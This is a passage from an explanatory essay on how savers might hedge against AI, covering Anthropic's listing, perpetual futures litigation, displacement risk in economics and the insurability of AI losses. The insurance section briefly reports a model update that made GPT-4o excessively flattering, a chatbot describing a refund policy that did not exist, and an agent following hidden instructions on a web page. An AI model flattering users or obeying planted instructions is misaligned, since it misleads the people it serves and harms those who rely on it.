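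A group whose members include the exchange operator Cboe and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued almost immediately. It argues that a future must involve delivery on a future date, which is impossible if the contract has no end date. If the group is right, the contracts are swaps, which fall mainly under the SEC and have much tighter limits on sales to the public. The exchanges reply that the law doesn't require a fixed end date and that many ordinary futures settle in cash.

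Judge Valerie Caproni refused to halt trading on 3 November because the group had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, but she thought it likely to win its argument that the CFTC had exceeded its powers. The CFTC's answer relies partly on Cboe's past statements. In May 2025 Cboe told the regulator that a contract with no expiry and regular funding payments was a future, according to Ledger Insights' *CFTC turns Cboe’s own words against it in stock perpetuals lawsuit* (2026). Cboe also sells bitcoin contracts that last up to ten years and work in much the same way. Cboe's change of mind is embarrassing, but it has little bearing on what the statute means, which a court has to decide.

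The case then passed to Judge Lorna Schofield, who set a hearing for 1 December on whether to suspend trading while the case continues. The SEC backed the CFTC on procedure but took no position on whether the contracts are futures. It has until 31 December to revoke the exchanges' rule changes and require a fuller review. The exchange operator CME is separately challenging the CFTC's approval of bitcoin perpetuals.

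These perpetual futures could suit someone worried about AI, because they don't expire and nobody knows when a shock might come. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, which speaks for the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, argues similarly in the CME case that perpetuals let businesses hedge risks that "do not follow a predictable timetable" without paying to replace expiring contracts, according to The Block's *Hyperliquid Policy Center files second brief backing CFTC in CME perpetual futures* (2026).

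However, the payments between traders can cost as much as the replacements. If buyers paid 0.01% of their position's value every eight hours, a year of cover would cost about 11% of that value.

Borrowing adds a more serious problem. Kalshi's first contracts let customers take positions worth up to 4.9 times their deposit. A customer who put down $1,000 and borrowed the maximum to buy a contract on Anthropic at its opening price would have lost about $630 by the end of the first day. A fall of about 20% would have wiped out the deposit, and exchanges close positions before that point. A customer whose position had been closed would receive nothing if Anthropic's shares later rose tenfold because AI was replacing workers.

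The seller may also be unable to pay. A seller's deposit on the same terms would cover a rise of about 20%, but AI stocks in Chen's model return about 150% in the year of a singularity. If most of that came in one jump, sellers' deposits would cover less than a seventh of what they owed. The exchange's clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, would have to pay the rest. The owner of an ordinary share does not depend on another trader's deposit.

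### What changed in 2026

The two listings were the largest on record:

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| Opening price | $150 | $111.50 |
| Money raised in the main offering | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Company value at the offer price | about $1.77 trillion | about $1.1 trillion |

Savers can invest in xAI only by buying shares in SpaceX, which also makes rockets and satellites. Anthropic is the first large American developer whose shares the public can buy mainly for its AI models. It confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and published a version in October. It planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold about 980 million at $83.

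Those 980 million shares are roughly 7% of the company. If one also counts stock options and other rights to receive shares, they are closer to 5%, and the company's value would be about $1.5 trillion. The seven co-founders together hold about 1.7 billion shares, including some options, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is well over one and a half times as many as all the buyers in the public offering combined.

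Public shareholders also have little say in how Anthropic is run. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and is held by a company the founders own. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

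For a household that wants a hedge, the board's possible decisions matter more than the lack of votes. During a dangerous advance in AI, the directors could slow down or withhold a product, and shareholders could not overrule them. That might be good for the world and for the jobs of people in the household, but it would reduce the payout on the shares.

Most of the other shares will become available in stages. Existing owners agreed to a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period, and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the timetable in the prospectus from before Anthropic enlarged the offering:

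| When | Shares that owners may begin to sell |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | up to 316 million |
| First 76 days, including the first day | up to about 1.6 billion |
| Just after the 2026 annual results | up to a further 1.7 billion |
| After the next quarter's results, or 180 days if sooner | up to a further 3 billion |
| After the results for the third quarter of 2027, or 365 days if sooner | up to a further 1.9 billion |

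More batches follow between these dates. The founders must keep most of their shares until the last date but can sell up to 29% from the 180-day stage.

Chen's model assumes that the owners of AI sell none of their holdings to households. Anthropic's founders, employees and early investors will now be able to sell theirs. The dates only set when they can first sell, and many may keep their shares.

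If many shareholders sell at once, people who have already bought will lose money. The strategist Michael Kramer, quoted by Financial Express, points to Cerebras, an AI chipmaker that listed in May 2026. Its shares fell in late September as its lock-ups ended. Such a fall would make the hedge cheaper for households that have yet to buy.

### What listing does not solve

The public has gained access to Anthropic only after an enormous rise in its value. FTX, a crypto exchange that collapsed in 2022, owned roughly 8% of the company, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake to institutional buyers in 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, from a marketplace for private shares, gives the proceeds as $884 million, though reports at the time put that figure on only about two-thirds of the stake. Depending on which is right, the sale valued the whole company at between $11 billion and $17 billion. At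 the offer price in November 2026 it was worth 65 to 100 times as much. (The buyers' own gain was smaller, because Anthropic has since issued many new shares.)

A higher price means less protection for each dollar. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $10 trillion in a world where AI had displaced large numbers of workers. An investor who put in $1,000 when the company was valued at $17 billion would then have about $590,000, before dilution from new shares. The same $1,000 invested at a $1.1 trillion valuation would grow to about $9,100. The early buyer took a much larger risk that Anthropic would fail, so the comparison does not show that $83 was too much to pay. But a worker with modest savings could have bought useful protection at the earlier price and can buy very little now.

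The shares could also disappoint even if AI does well. The offer price valued Anthropic at about 16 times its yearly revenue, if every quarter matched the third quarter's $17 billion. Morningstar estimated the shares' fair value at $92, while Melius Research expects them to reach $155 within two years, according to The Tech Portal. Investors who bought at the opening price were down 13% by the end of the day, while those who received shares in the offering were up 17%. Some British savers also received shares at the offer price, through a separate offer Anthropic ran for them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

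The larger limit is that most people own few shares of any kind. In 2025 the richest 1% of American households held about half of all shares and mutual funds owned by households, and the poorer half held about 1%, according to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts. These figures leave out workplace pensions, which are spread more evenly. If the poorer half owned 1% of Anthropic, its stake would be worth about $11 billion at the offer price, or roughly $165 per household. Even if that grew tenfold, to roughly $1,650, it would replace less than two months of the $12,500 a year that the household in the last section stood to lose.

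So a listing removes the legal barrier, but people with little savings still can't buy much. This weakens the case that the accredited-investor test is the main reason workers lack a hedge. If the SEC abolished the test, someone with $2,000 in the bank could buy at most $2,000 of private AI shares, and might be unwise to do so. The test matters more to people who have perhaps $100,000 to $500,000 in savings and depend on wages that AI could reduce.

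### What remains closed

OpenAI is still private. Its listing has slipped to the first half of 2027, and it is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. A saver who thinks the lower price is a bargain cannot buy shares unless they pass the SEC's test and OpenAI agrees to sell to them.

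The same rules still apply to younger AI companies. If one of them overtakes OpenAI and Anthropic, the public may again have to wait to invest until it is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A worker who buys a broad share index today owns none of these companies directly. A wider exemption would let funds for ordinary savers hold more of them, though it could not give savers a stake in firms that have not been founded yet.

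## Why can nobody buy a share in firms that do not exist yet?

Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021. Someone who had owned every company in the world a year earlier, listed and private, would have owned no part of it, and no change to the rules on private shares would have helped. Economists sometimes treat ownership of future firms and ideas as a kind of capital, but nobody can sell it today. This is a serious problem for a household that wants a hedge, because the firms that gain most from AI may not exist yet.

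### A fund that owns every existing firm

Suppose a fund owns every firm in an economy, and the firms together earn profits of 100 a year. Innovation then raises total profits to 150, but new firms, which the fund does not own, earn 90 of this. The old firms earn the remaining 60, so the fund's income falls by 40%.

The fund can buy shares in the new firms once they exist, but buying them does not recover its loss. If every share costs 15 times its yearly profit, the fund's holdings have fallen from 1,500 to 900, while the new firms are worth 1,350. Selling 100 of old shares to buy 100 of new ones still leaves the fund with 900, which is 40% of a market it used to own outright. After buying, it will share in any further growth of the new firms, but the gain from zero to 1,350 went to their original owners.

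Real index funds face the same dilution. Gârleanu and Panageas (2022), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, explain that when new companies join a share index, the number of index "shares" has to rise by a factor of

1 + (value of the added firms) / (value of the firms already in the index)

In the example this is 1 + 1,350/900, or 2.5. Dividing total profits of 150 by 2.5 gives 60 per original share, the same as the fund earned before it bought anything. In data starting around 1960, dividends per share of the S&P 500 grew about 2% a year more slowly than the dividends of all American companies. Over 30 years, that gap would leave an index investor's dividends about 45% lower than if they had kept pace.

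Not all of that gap is a loss to existing owners. A new firm that raises money and spends it on machines adds those machines to the economy without taking anything from anyone. Some companies that join the S&P 500 have been on the stock market for years, so investors could have owned them before they joined.

### Why people alive today cannot insure one another

Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012) modelled this danger in *Displacement risk and asset returns* and named it displacement risk. In their model of overlapping generations, some people die each year and others arrive, either as workers or as entrepreneurs with ideas for new products. New products raise total output, but they also take customers from existing products and make older workers' skills less useful.

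The working-paper version, Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2009), in *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns*, has numbers that show how unequal the effects can be. If A is the number of products, the baseline values imply the following, leaving aside ordinary productivity growth:

| | Changes in proportion to | Effect of 10% more products |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | A^0.2 | 1.9% higher |
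| An older worker's earnings | A^−0.7 | 6.5% lower |
| Profit on an existing product | A^−4.8 | 37% lower |

Existing firms also receive a tenth of the value of the new products, so their total profits fall by 33% rather than 37%. A 10% rise in one year would be exceptional, since the baseline average is about 1.25%.

People in this model can trade any claim on the outcome of innovation, so their market is complete by the usual definition. It still can't protect them as a group, because innovation hurts all of them and the people who gain from it are not in the market yet. A future entrepreneur might have agreed to give up part of her profits in a year of great innovation in return for support in a year of little innovation. But by the time she can sign a contract, she knows which kind of year it is and has no reason to share. Chen's AI owners, by contrast, already exist and could sell protection,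 but he assumes that they don't.

This affects the weight that investors put on money in different states of the world, which was m(s) in the pricing formula at the start. With constant relative risk aversion of γ, the weight becomes

m = β × G^(−γ) × D^(−γ)

β is the weight on well-being next year and G is the growth of total consumption. D is the displacement factor, meaning the share of next year's consumption that goes to people already alive today, divided by the fraction of them who survive. Suppose total consumption grows by 2% but D is 0.97. Each survivor then consumes about 1% less than before. With risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth about 4% more to them than if consumption had not changed. Someone who looked only at total consumption would conclude that it was worth 8% less. A year can therefore look good in the national statistics and still be one in which people need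 a hedge to pay out.

### Displacement in household spending

To measure D, Gârleanu and colleagues used the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which records what American households spend. If generations shared all their risks, a household's spending could vary with the date, its size and the age of its members, but not with the year its head reached working age. They tested this prediction on 52,245 household records from 1980 to 2003 and firmly rejected it.

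For people who reached working age between 1927 and 1995, the gap in spending between one year's cohort and the next had a standard deviation of 3.0%. The permanent part of this variation, which represents displacement in the model, had a standard deviation of 1.8% to 2.3%, compared with about 3.3% for yearly growth in total consumption. If the permanent shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of about 2% a year, cohorts ten years apart would typically differ by about 6% for the rest of their lives, on top of any steady trend. The method cannot separate steady trends in age, date and cohort, so it measures how much displacement varies but not its average size.

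Investors could partly hedge against these shocks with growth shares, which are expensive relative to the firm's accounting value. Growth shares tended to beat cheap "value" shares by roughly 3% to 4% for each permanent 1% gain of one cohort over the cohort before it. Gârleanu and colleagues reason that growth firms will own some of the new products of the future. Investors paid for this protection with lower returns. From 1927 to 2007, the most expensive tenth of shares returned about 3.3% a year less than the cheapest tenth, measured in logarithms.

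The evidence that generations share risk badly is stronger than the evidence that innovation is the reason, since people who come of age in a depression or a war may also spend less for decades. But Gârleanu and colleagues found that growth shares did better when the number of trademarks, a rough measure of innovation, rose faster. They also followed older households directly from 1984 to 2003 and found a correlation of 0.27 between the displacement factor and the return on value shares minus the return on growth shares. Their model predicts a positive correlation, but with about 20 yearly observations, one of this size could easily be chance.

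Another simulation of overlapping generations, *Generational Risk*, found "relatively little generational risk" in its baseline, which suggests that generations do not necessarily face very different risks. But its shocks are to productivity and the depreciation of capital, and it does not model new firms taking profits from old ones, so it provides little evidence about displacement.

### Founders who are already alive

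Most of the people who will found important AI companies in the next ten years are alive now, and many are adults. The 2012 paper doesn't explain why they can't sell a share of their future success. It also leaves out inequality within a generation. *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018) reports that this accounts for most inequality in income, consumption and wealth.

In their model, any household may happen to have a valuable idea. It sells the idea to a firm and keeps part of the value, but it cannot sell a claim on ideas it has not had yet. Shareholders therefore miss some of the gains from innovation, even when they own the firm that innovates. Those gains go to the innovators, who include founders, skilled employees, executives and early private investors.

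A small example shows why this can make people worse off. Suppose 100 households each consume 1. Innovation raises the total from 100 to 110, but one household gets 21 and the other 99 share the remaining 89, or about 0.90 each. Nobody knows beforehand which household will gain. For a household with risk aversion of 4, facing this lottery is as bad as losing about 10% of its consumption for certain. If all 100 could have sold their future ideas to a common fund, each would consume 1.10.

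Owning shares in the firm where future founders work does not give an investor a share in the firms they later start. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, but a stake in OpenAI gave its investors no claim on Anthropic. New firms often grow out of their founders' earlier jobs. Kogan and colleagues cite a study of fast-growing American companies in which 71% of founders said they had copied or modified an idea they came across in an earlier job.

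How much existing shareholders lose also depends on the technology. If firms can use an advance only by investing in new equipment, it makes old equipment less valuable and hurts firms that own a lot of it. An advance that makes all workers more productive, whatever equipment they use, raises the profits of existing firms too. AI could do either. An insurer that adds AI to its claims department may keep the gains for its shareholders, but it may also lose customers to a new company designed around AI.

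Kogan and colleagues tested the model by estimating the value of new patents from how share prices reacted to them. When new patents were worth more relative to the economy, inequality tended to rise, the stock market did worse, and growth shares did better than value shares. These results fit the model, but the estimate covers only the patents of listed companies. It misses private firms and unpatented inventions, which savers cannot buy.

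### Why the contract is so hard to write

A saver who wanted a share in the firms of 2040 would have to buy it from their future founders. Some of those founders are children, and some are not yet born. The rest do not know that they will found these firms, so the saver would need contracts with a very large number of people, almost none of whom will found a valuable firm.

Some institutions do share risk between generations of savers. Hombert and Lyonnet estimate that French life insurers, which manage €1.4 trillion, shift 1.4% of the value of savings between cohorts in an average year. The insurers build up reserves in good markets and draw on them in bad ones, and later customers inherit what is left. This can spread a loss over more people. But a future founder does not have to buy a policy, so her gains would never enter the pool.

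A founder cannot commit her future labour, even if she wants to. Suppose a student sells 90% of the profits of any company she ever starts. A court could make her hand over money, but it could not make her come up with ideas or develop them. Economists call human capital inalienable for this reason. With only 10% of the profits left, she might prefer a salaried job. Kogan and colleagues cite work showing that the best available contract between an entrepreneur and investors must leave the entrepreneur a large part of any success, because full insurance would remove the incentive to succeed.

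A buyer also cannot check an idea that does not exist yet. Once the idea exists, the buyer may no longer need a founder who has described it in enough detail to prove its value. People who expect to do well may also be more likely to refuse the buyer's offer. Suppose one graduate in 1,000 will found a company worth $100 million. A 10% stake in whatever a random graduate founds is then worth $10,000 on average, and a fund might offer each graduate that amount. If half of the future founders refuse because they already suspect they will do well, while nearly everyone else accepts, the stakes the fund buys are worth only about $5,000 each. The fund then has to cut its offer, which leads more of the good prospects to refuse.

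A tax avoids much of this because it does not require the founder's consent. A contract on national income would not have to identify her, but someone would still have to take the other side.

### How much do venture funds help?

Venture funds buy shares in start-ups before anyone knows which will succeed. That is early enough for a hedge because the price does not yet include the gains. Gârleanu and Panageas treat the financial industry as a costly way to share the risk of new firms. In their model, entrepreneurs are keen to sell shares because only a few of them will have valuable products. Each fund buys from some entrepreneurs, and buying from more of them costs more.

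In the draft's baseline, firms that sell no shares to outsiders own three-sevenths of the products that entrants bring. The founders of the other entrants keep about 20% of the shares in their firms. Outside investors can therefore buy about 46% (0.8 × 4/7) of the entrants' value.

In the earlier example, 46% of the entrants' profits is 41. If the fund's investors had bought all of that in advance, they would now receive 60 + 41, or 101. That would put them almost exactly where they started, in an economy that had grown by half. But they would have had to pay for the stakes, and they would have lost much of that money if the wave of innovation had never come.

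Most investors would do worse than this because their venture fund would hold only some of the start-ups. In the baseline, each fund covers half of those on offer. In the extreme case where a single start-up earns everything, investors whose fund missed it receive 60. Those whose fund owned it receive 142, because the fund put the same money into half as many firms and so had twice the stake in each. For someone with risk aversion of 4, an even chance of 60 or 142 is worth the same as a certain 74, so venture funds would make up about a third of the loss of 40. Real-world success is less concentrated, which would make the funds more useful, but Gârleanu and Panageas call their numbers preliminary, and the result should not carry much weight.

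In this model, venture funds earn about 1.9 percentage points a year more than listed shares, even though they gain when new firms displace old ones. Hedges usually earn low returns, as AI stocks do in Chen's model, because investors value the protection. But venture investors also demand compensation for the risk of being in the wrong fund, which raises returns by more than the protection lowers them.

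The fortunes of rich families suggest that access to private deals is not enough. Gârleanu and Panageas followed the families on the 2003 *Forbes* list of American billionaires. By 2016 the families' combined wealth had about doubled, and the median family had done no better than the S&P 500. The total wealth of American billionaires had quadrupled, mainly because new people had joined the list. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since some newcomers crossed the fixed $1 billion threshold only because prices and markets rose. Still, most of the original families did not share in the newcomers' gains, even though they could afford almost any venture fund.

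Pension funds could in principle buy this kind of protection for workers. Gârleanu and Panageas argue that if new technology makes workers' skills obsolete as fast as it erodes old firms' profits, a pension fund that acts in its members' interests should invest in new firms.

### Start-up stakes held by listed companies

Savers also own a little of some start-ups through listed companies. For example, Amazon and Google together held at least 18% of Anthropic when it listed. If the old firms in the example had owned 18% of the entrants, the fund would have received 76 instead of 60, before subtracting the cost of the stakes. The old firms would have had to own 44% for the fund to receive its original 100.

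Anthropic may be an unusually favourable case. Its founders own only about a tenth of it, partly because training large AI models takes so much money that they had to sell shares to outsiders early. Founders who needed little capital could keep almost all of their company until it was worth a great deal. AI might make such companies more common if it can do work that founders now have to raise money and hire staff to do.

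Estimates of how much of the value of new products goes to existing firms differ widely. The share is 10% in the baseline of Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas and about 81% in that of Gârleanu and Panageas. The 10% helps the earlier model match share valuations and returns, and the 81% helps the later one match economic growth and the rate at which new firms enter the market, but neither is a direct measurement. A broad index of today's shares would capture most of the value of new products if the higher figure is closer to what happens with AI, but only about a tenth if the lower one is.

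## What will insurers cover, and who could cover the rest?

AI shares would probably fall after a serious accident, so the people harmed would need money from another source. Insurers pay after most fires and storms, but many are now preparing to exclude AI from their coverage.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers often judge a new risk by conditions that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists eight and condenses them to six, while *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine. Four requirements mainly make AI hard to insure. An insurer needs a record of past losses, losses that do not all happen at once, a limit on how large they can get, and a way to establish what caused them.

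The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, graded generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) against the nine conditions in October 2025. According to CSIS, AI failed three, struggled with five and passed one. CSIS lists the three failures twice, and the lists differ. Both include the maximum possible loss and the insurer's ignorance of what customers do with AI, but the third failure is loss frequency in one list and average loss in the other. An insurer needs both numbers to calculate an expected loss.

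Insurers know from decades of claims what a warehouse fire usually costs. AI losses so far have varied too widely for their average to be a good guide to the next claim. They range from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

The record also goes out of date quickly. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so a two-year-old claim involves agents that could only handle tasks about 1/64 as long as today's agents can. The same report estimates that incidents roughly quadrupled from 2023 to 2025 while the use of AI grew about twentyfold, which would mean incidents per use fell by 80%. It calls the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and a fall in small errors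 would reveal little about the risk of a rare disaster.

Independence matters even more, because it lets an insurer promise far more than it holds. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 1,000 firms, and each firm has a 1% chance a year of losing the full amount. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will face more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so $20 million will almost always be enough. Now suppose every firm uses the same AI model and the losses come only from faults in it. Each year there is a 99% chance that no firm claims and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer needs $1 billion to be sure of paying every claim.

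If the owners of that capital want an extra 5% a year for putting it at risk, the insurer has to charge about $60 million, compared with $11 million if the losses are independent. The higher premium is six times the expected loss, although no firm has become more likely to suffer a loss.

### How one fault becomes thousands of claims

Actual AI customers fall between these extremes. Three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supply the models behind roughly 80% of business use. If one of them released a faulty update, the products built on that model would start to use it at about the same time, and hospitals, lenders and law firms that have never dealt with one another would make the same kind of mistake. Some would claim on cyber policies and others on professional or general liability policies, so an insurer that watches only one type of policy may not notice how exposed it is. Many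 of the claims would reach the same reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, describes the fear as a mistake by one AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Faults have already spread this way without causing a catastrophe. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and withdrew the update about a week later. Researchers also found a security flaw that affected every agent on Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce. Firms can limit the damage by keeping another provider's model ready, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most application developers do. A spare model protects against an outage, but helps much less if the first model keeps running and gives wrong answers that nobody notices. The common cause could also be legal, since one appeal ruling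 that widened liability for AI would raise the cost of claims everywhere at once.

An insurer can limit its loss by capping each policy, but 10,000 policies capped at $5 million each still leave $50 billion at risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses $50 billion as a rough boundary and predicts that private insurers will cover some disasters below that size and almost none above it. For comparison, it puts American losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars.

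Someone also has to establish what caused each loss. When an AI agent makes a bad payment, the fault might lie with the model, the firm that set up the agent, the employee who instructed it, or a web page with hidden instructions that the agent followed. The page may have changed by the time an investigator looks. An insurer that excludes faults in the underlying model can enforce the exclusion only if the customer kept detailed logs.

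### What insurers were selling in late 2026

Most AI cover today is accidental. Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to Hindustan Times. Insurers call this silent cover. They never charged for it, and some want to stop providing it.

Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. By mid-year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

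The count of 2,369 filings overstates how much cover has disappeared. More than 60 insurance groups have filed, according to CSIS, so many of the filings are probably from the same group for different states or subsidiaries. Some groups have obtained the option to apply the exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, adopts Verisk's forms automatically and has said it has no current plans to apply the exclusion.

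Some proposed exclusions are worded very broadly. One from the insurer W.R. Berkley applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover for a claim because an opposing lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

A few specialists sell policies that cover AI explicitly, but with low limits. Munich Re pays up to $50 million if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, also offers up to $50 million, and its competitor Armilla offers up to $25 million. Some AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out every large language model.

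OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, but developers need far more. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told reporters for a Hindustan Times article that the biggest developers would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also says it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all", according to the passage of its registration statement in National Law Review. Companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not estimates. But they fit what insurers offer, since a $50 million policy equals about six and a half hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter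 of 2026.

### How to price a disaster that has never happened

An insurer with no record of claims from AI disasters can start from imagined ones. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible disasters, including what would cause them and what might contain the damage. Separate underwriters then estimate how likely each disaster is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again with new scenarios.

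American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In a 2024 federal exercise, they had to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the wind and the contaminated area, so insurers could look up which buildings and workers they covered there and add up the claims. They did not have to estimate the chance of such an attack, and for AI that chance may be harder to estimate than the losses.

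The simplest model in *Dark Speculation* adds up losses over time:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the cost of one of them. If disasters arrive at a steady rate that is unrelated to their cost, the expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average cost. Suppose underwriters consider three separate scenarios:

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
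|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty medical model in many hospitals | 2% | $3 billion | $60 million |
| Attack on a payment network | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Attack on a power grid | 0.5% | $40 billion | $200 million |

The total is $360 million a year. An insurer that relied only on past losses would estimate zero if none of the three scenarios had ever happened. The total rises whenever someone thinks of a new scenario, so early estimates will tend to be too low. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the method can also calm exaggerated fears, since underwriters may find a frightening story unlikely once they see all its details. They want the writers and underwriters to stay independent of each other, which should help because people who have spent weeks on a story may overestimate how likely it is.

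The method can identify which assumptions matter but can't test whether they are right. The total would be $180 million if the true chance of the grid attack were 0.05% and about $2.2 billion if it were 5%, and decades could pass before anyone knew which probability was closer to the truth.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts more weight on testing. Its contributors come from insurers, AI developers and research groups such as GovAI, but its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which sells AI cover. That is a reason for some caution about its claim that businesses could have billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030. It sets out eight components that insurers would need:

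| Component | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| Incident data | A shared record of failures and near misses |
| Catastrophe modelling | Estimates of how many customers one fault could hit |
| Standards | Minimum safety requirements that an auditor can check |
| Contract design | Clear wording on which AI losses a policy covers |
| Risk evaluation | Tests of each customer's system, including attempts to break it |
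| Pricing | A premium based on those tests and on how much the customer uses AI |
| Monitoring | Repeated tests and usage data while the policy runs |
| Claims management | Investigations that add to the incident data |

The report combines the results in a formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a bank's AI agent handles a million conversations a year. Tests suggest that one in 100,000 will contain a harmful error, and each error costs $5,000 on average. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. An insurer might multiply this by 0.8 for good safeguards, by 1.5 because regulators punish errors in banking, and by 1.3 for the risk that many of the insurer's customers have failures at the same time. With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is about $87,000.

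Tests can give a reasonable estimate of how often ordinary errors occur. Estimates for a catastrophe depend almost entirely on the accumulation factor, which is the most uncertain part, according to the report. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms that use the same model, the factor would have to be about 6 instead of 1.3.

Insurers have priced rare disasters with little data before. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. Later experience was much closer to the insurers' figure. But their engineers could inspect plants that changed little from year to year, whereas an AI developer may replace its main model several times during a one-year policy.

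### Harms that nobody has to pay for

A liability policy pays only what its owner legally owes to others, however high its limit. A translator who loses work to a cheaper AI service has no claim against the developer, because competition is not a legal wrong, so liability insurance doesn't cover displacement. It can help a household only after a disaster for which a court would hold some firm responsible.

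Contracts narrow this further. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms cap most of its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under that cap, a hospital that had paid $200,000 and lost $20 million could recover at most 1% of its loss from OpenAI. The hospital's patients never agreed to those terms, but they might have to prove that the developer was careless.

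A firm also cannot pay more than it has, and lawyers call it judgment-proof if the harm it might cause exceeds that amount. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% yearly risk of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but its own expected loss is only $100 million, because it goes bankrupt after paying the first $10 billion. It has no financial reason to buy more than $10 billion of cover, or to spend more on safety than it would if the harm were a tenth as large.

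*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), an earlier paper by the same author, proposes a law that would make developers of the most advanced models liable for catastrophic AI accidents even if they had not been careless. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable, and developers would have to carry insurance. The law would cap liability well above what a developer could pay by itself. The cap would make the risk easier to insure, but victims would bear any loss above it. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would only lead developers to do less, without making them more careful. At present, a developer cannot buy even $2 billion in cover.

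### Do insurers' conditions make AI safer?

Insured firms may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers can counter it with inspections, discounts and requirements, and in some industries they have done this effectively. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants and have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on what they find. The plants' mutual insurer, which its customers own, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a safety body. The institute once took warnings that a utility's chief executive had ignored to the company's board and the regulator, which led to his dismissal.

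In another example, American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims records to learn what was going wrong. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better monitoring equipment also helped.

Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging precedent. In a 2025 study described by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price, made shallow demands on customers' security and arguably financed further attacks by reimbursing ransoms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more positive and cites a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But the gap may only mean that careful firms are more likely to buy insurance.

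Trout argues that cover for AI catastrophes would work more like nuclear insurance. Insurers would have to pool their money to offer it, so no competitor could undercut them by asking for less, and customers could not leave because cover would be compulsory. Today, however, several specialists compete, and developers can go without cover. A company that takes in $50 million in a few hours has little reason to change a model to keep a $50 million policy. Insurers probably have more influence over smaller businesses, whose customers often refuse to deal with an uninsured supplier.

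Strict conditions can also discourage honesty. David Sacks, an investor on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes use an internal safety report as grounds to deny cover to a company's directors. This would penalise directors who ignore warnings, but might also make directors prefer not to receive them.

### How the United States covers nuclear accidents

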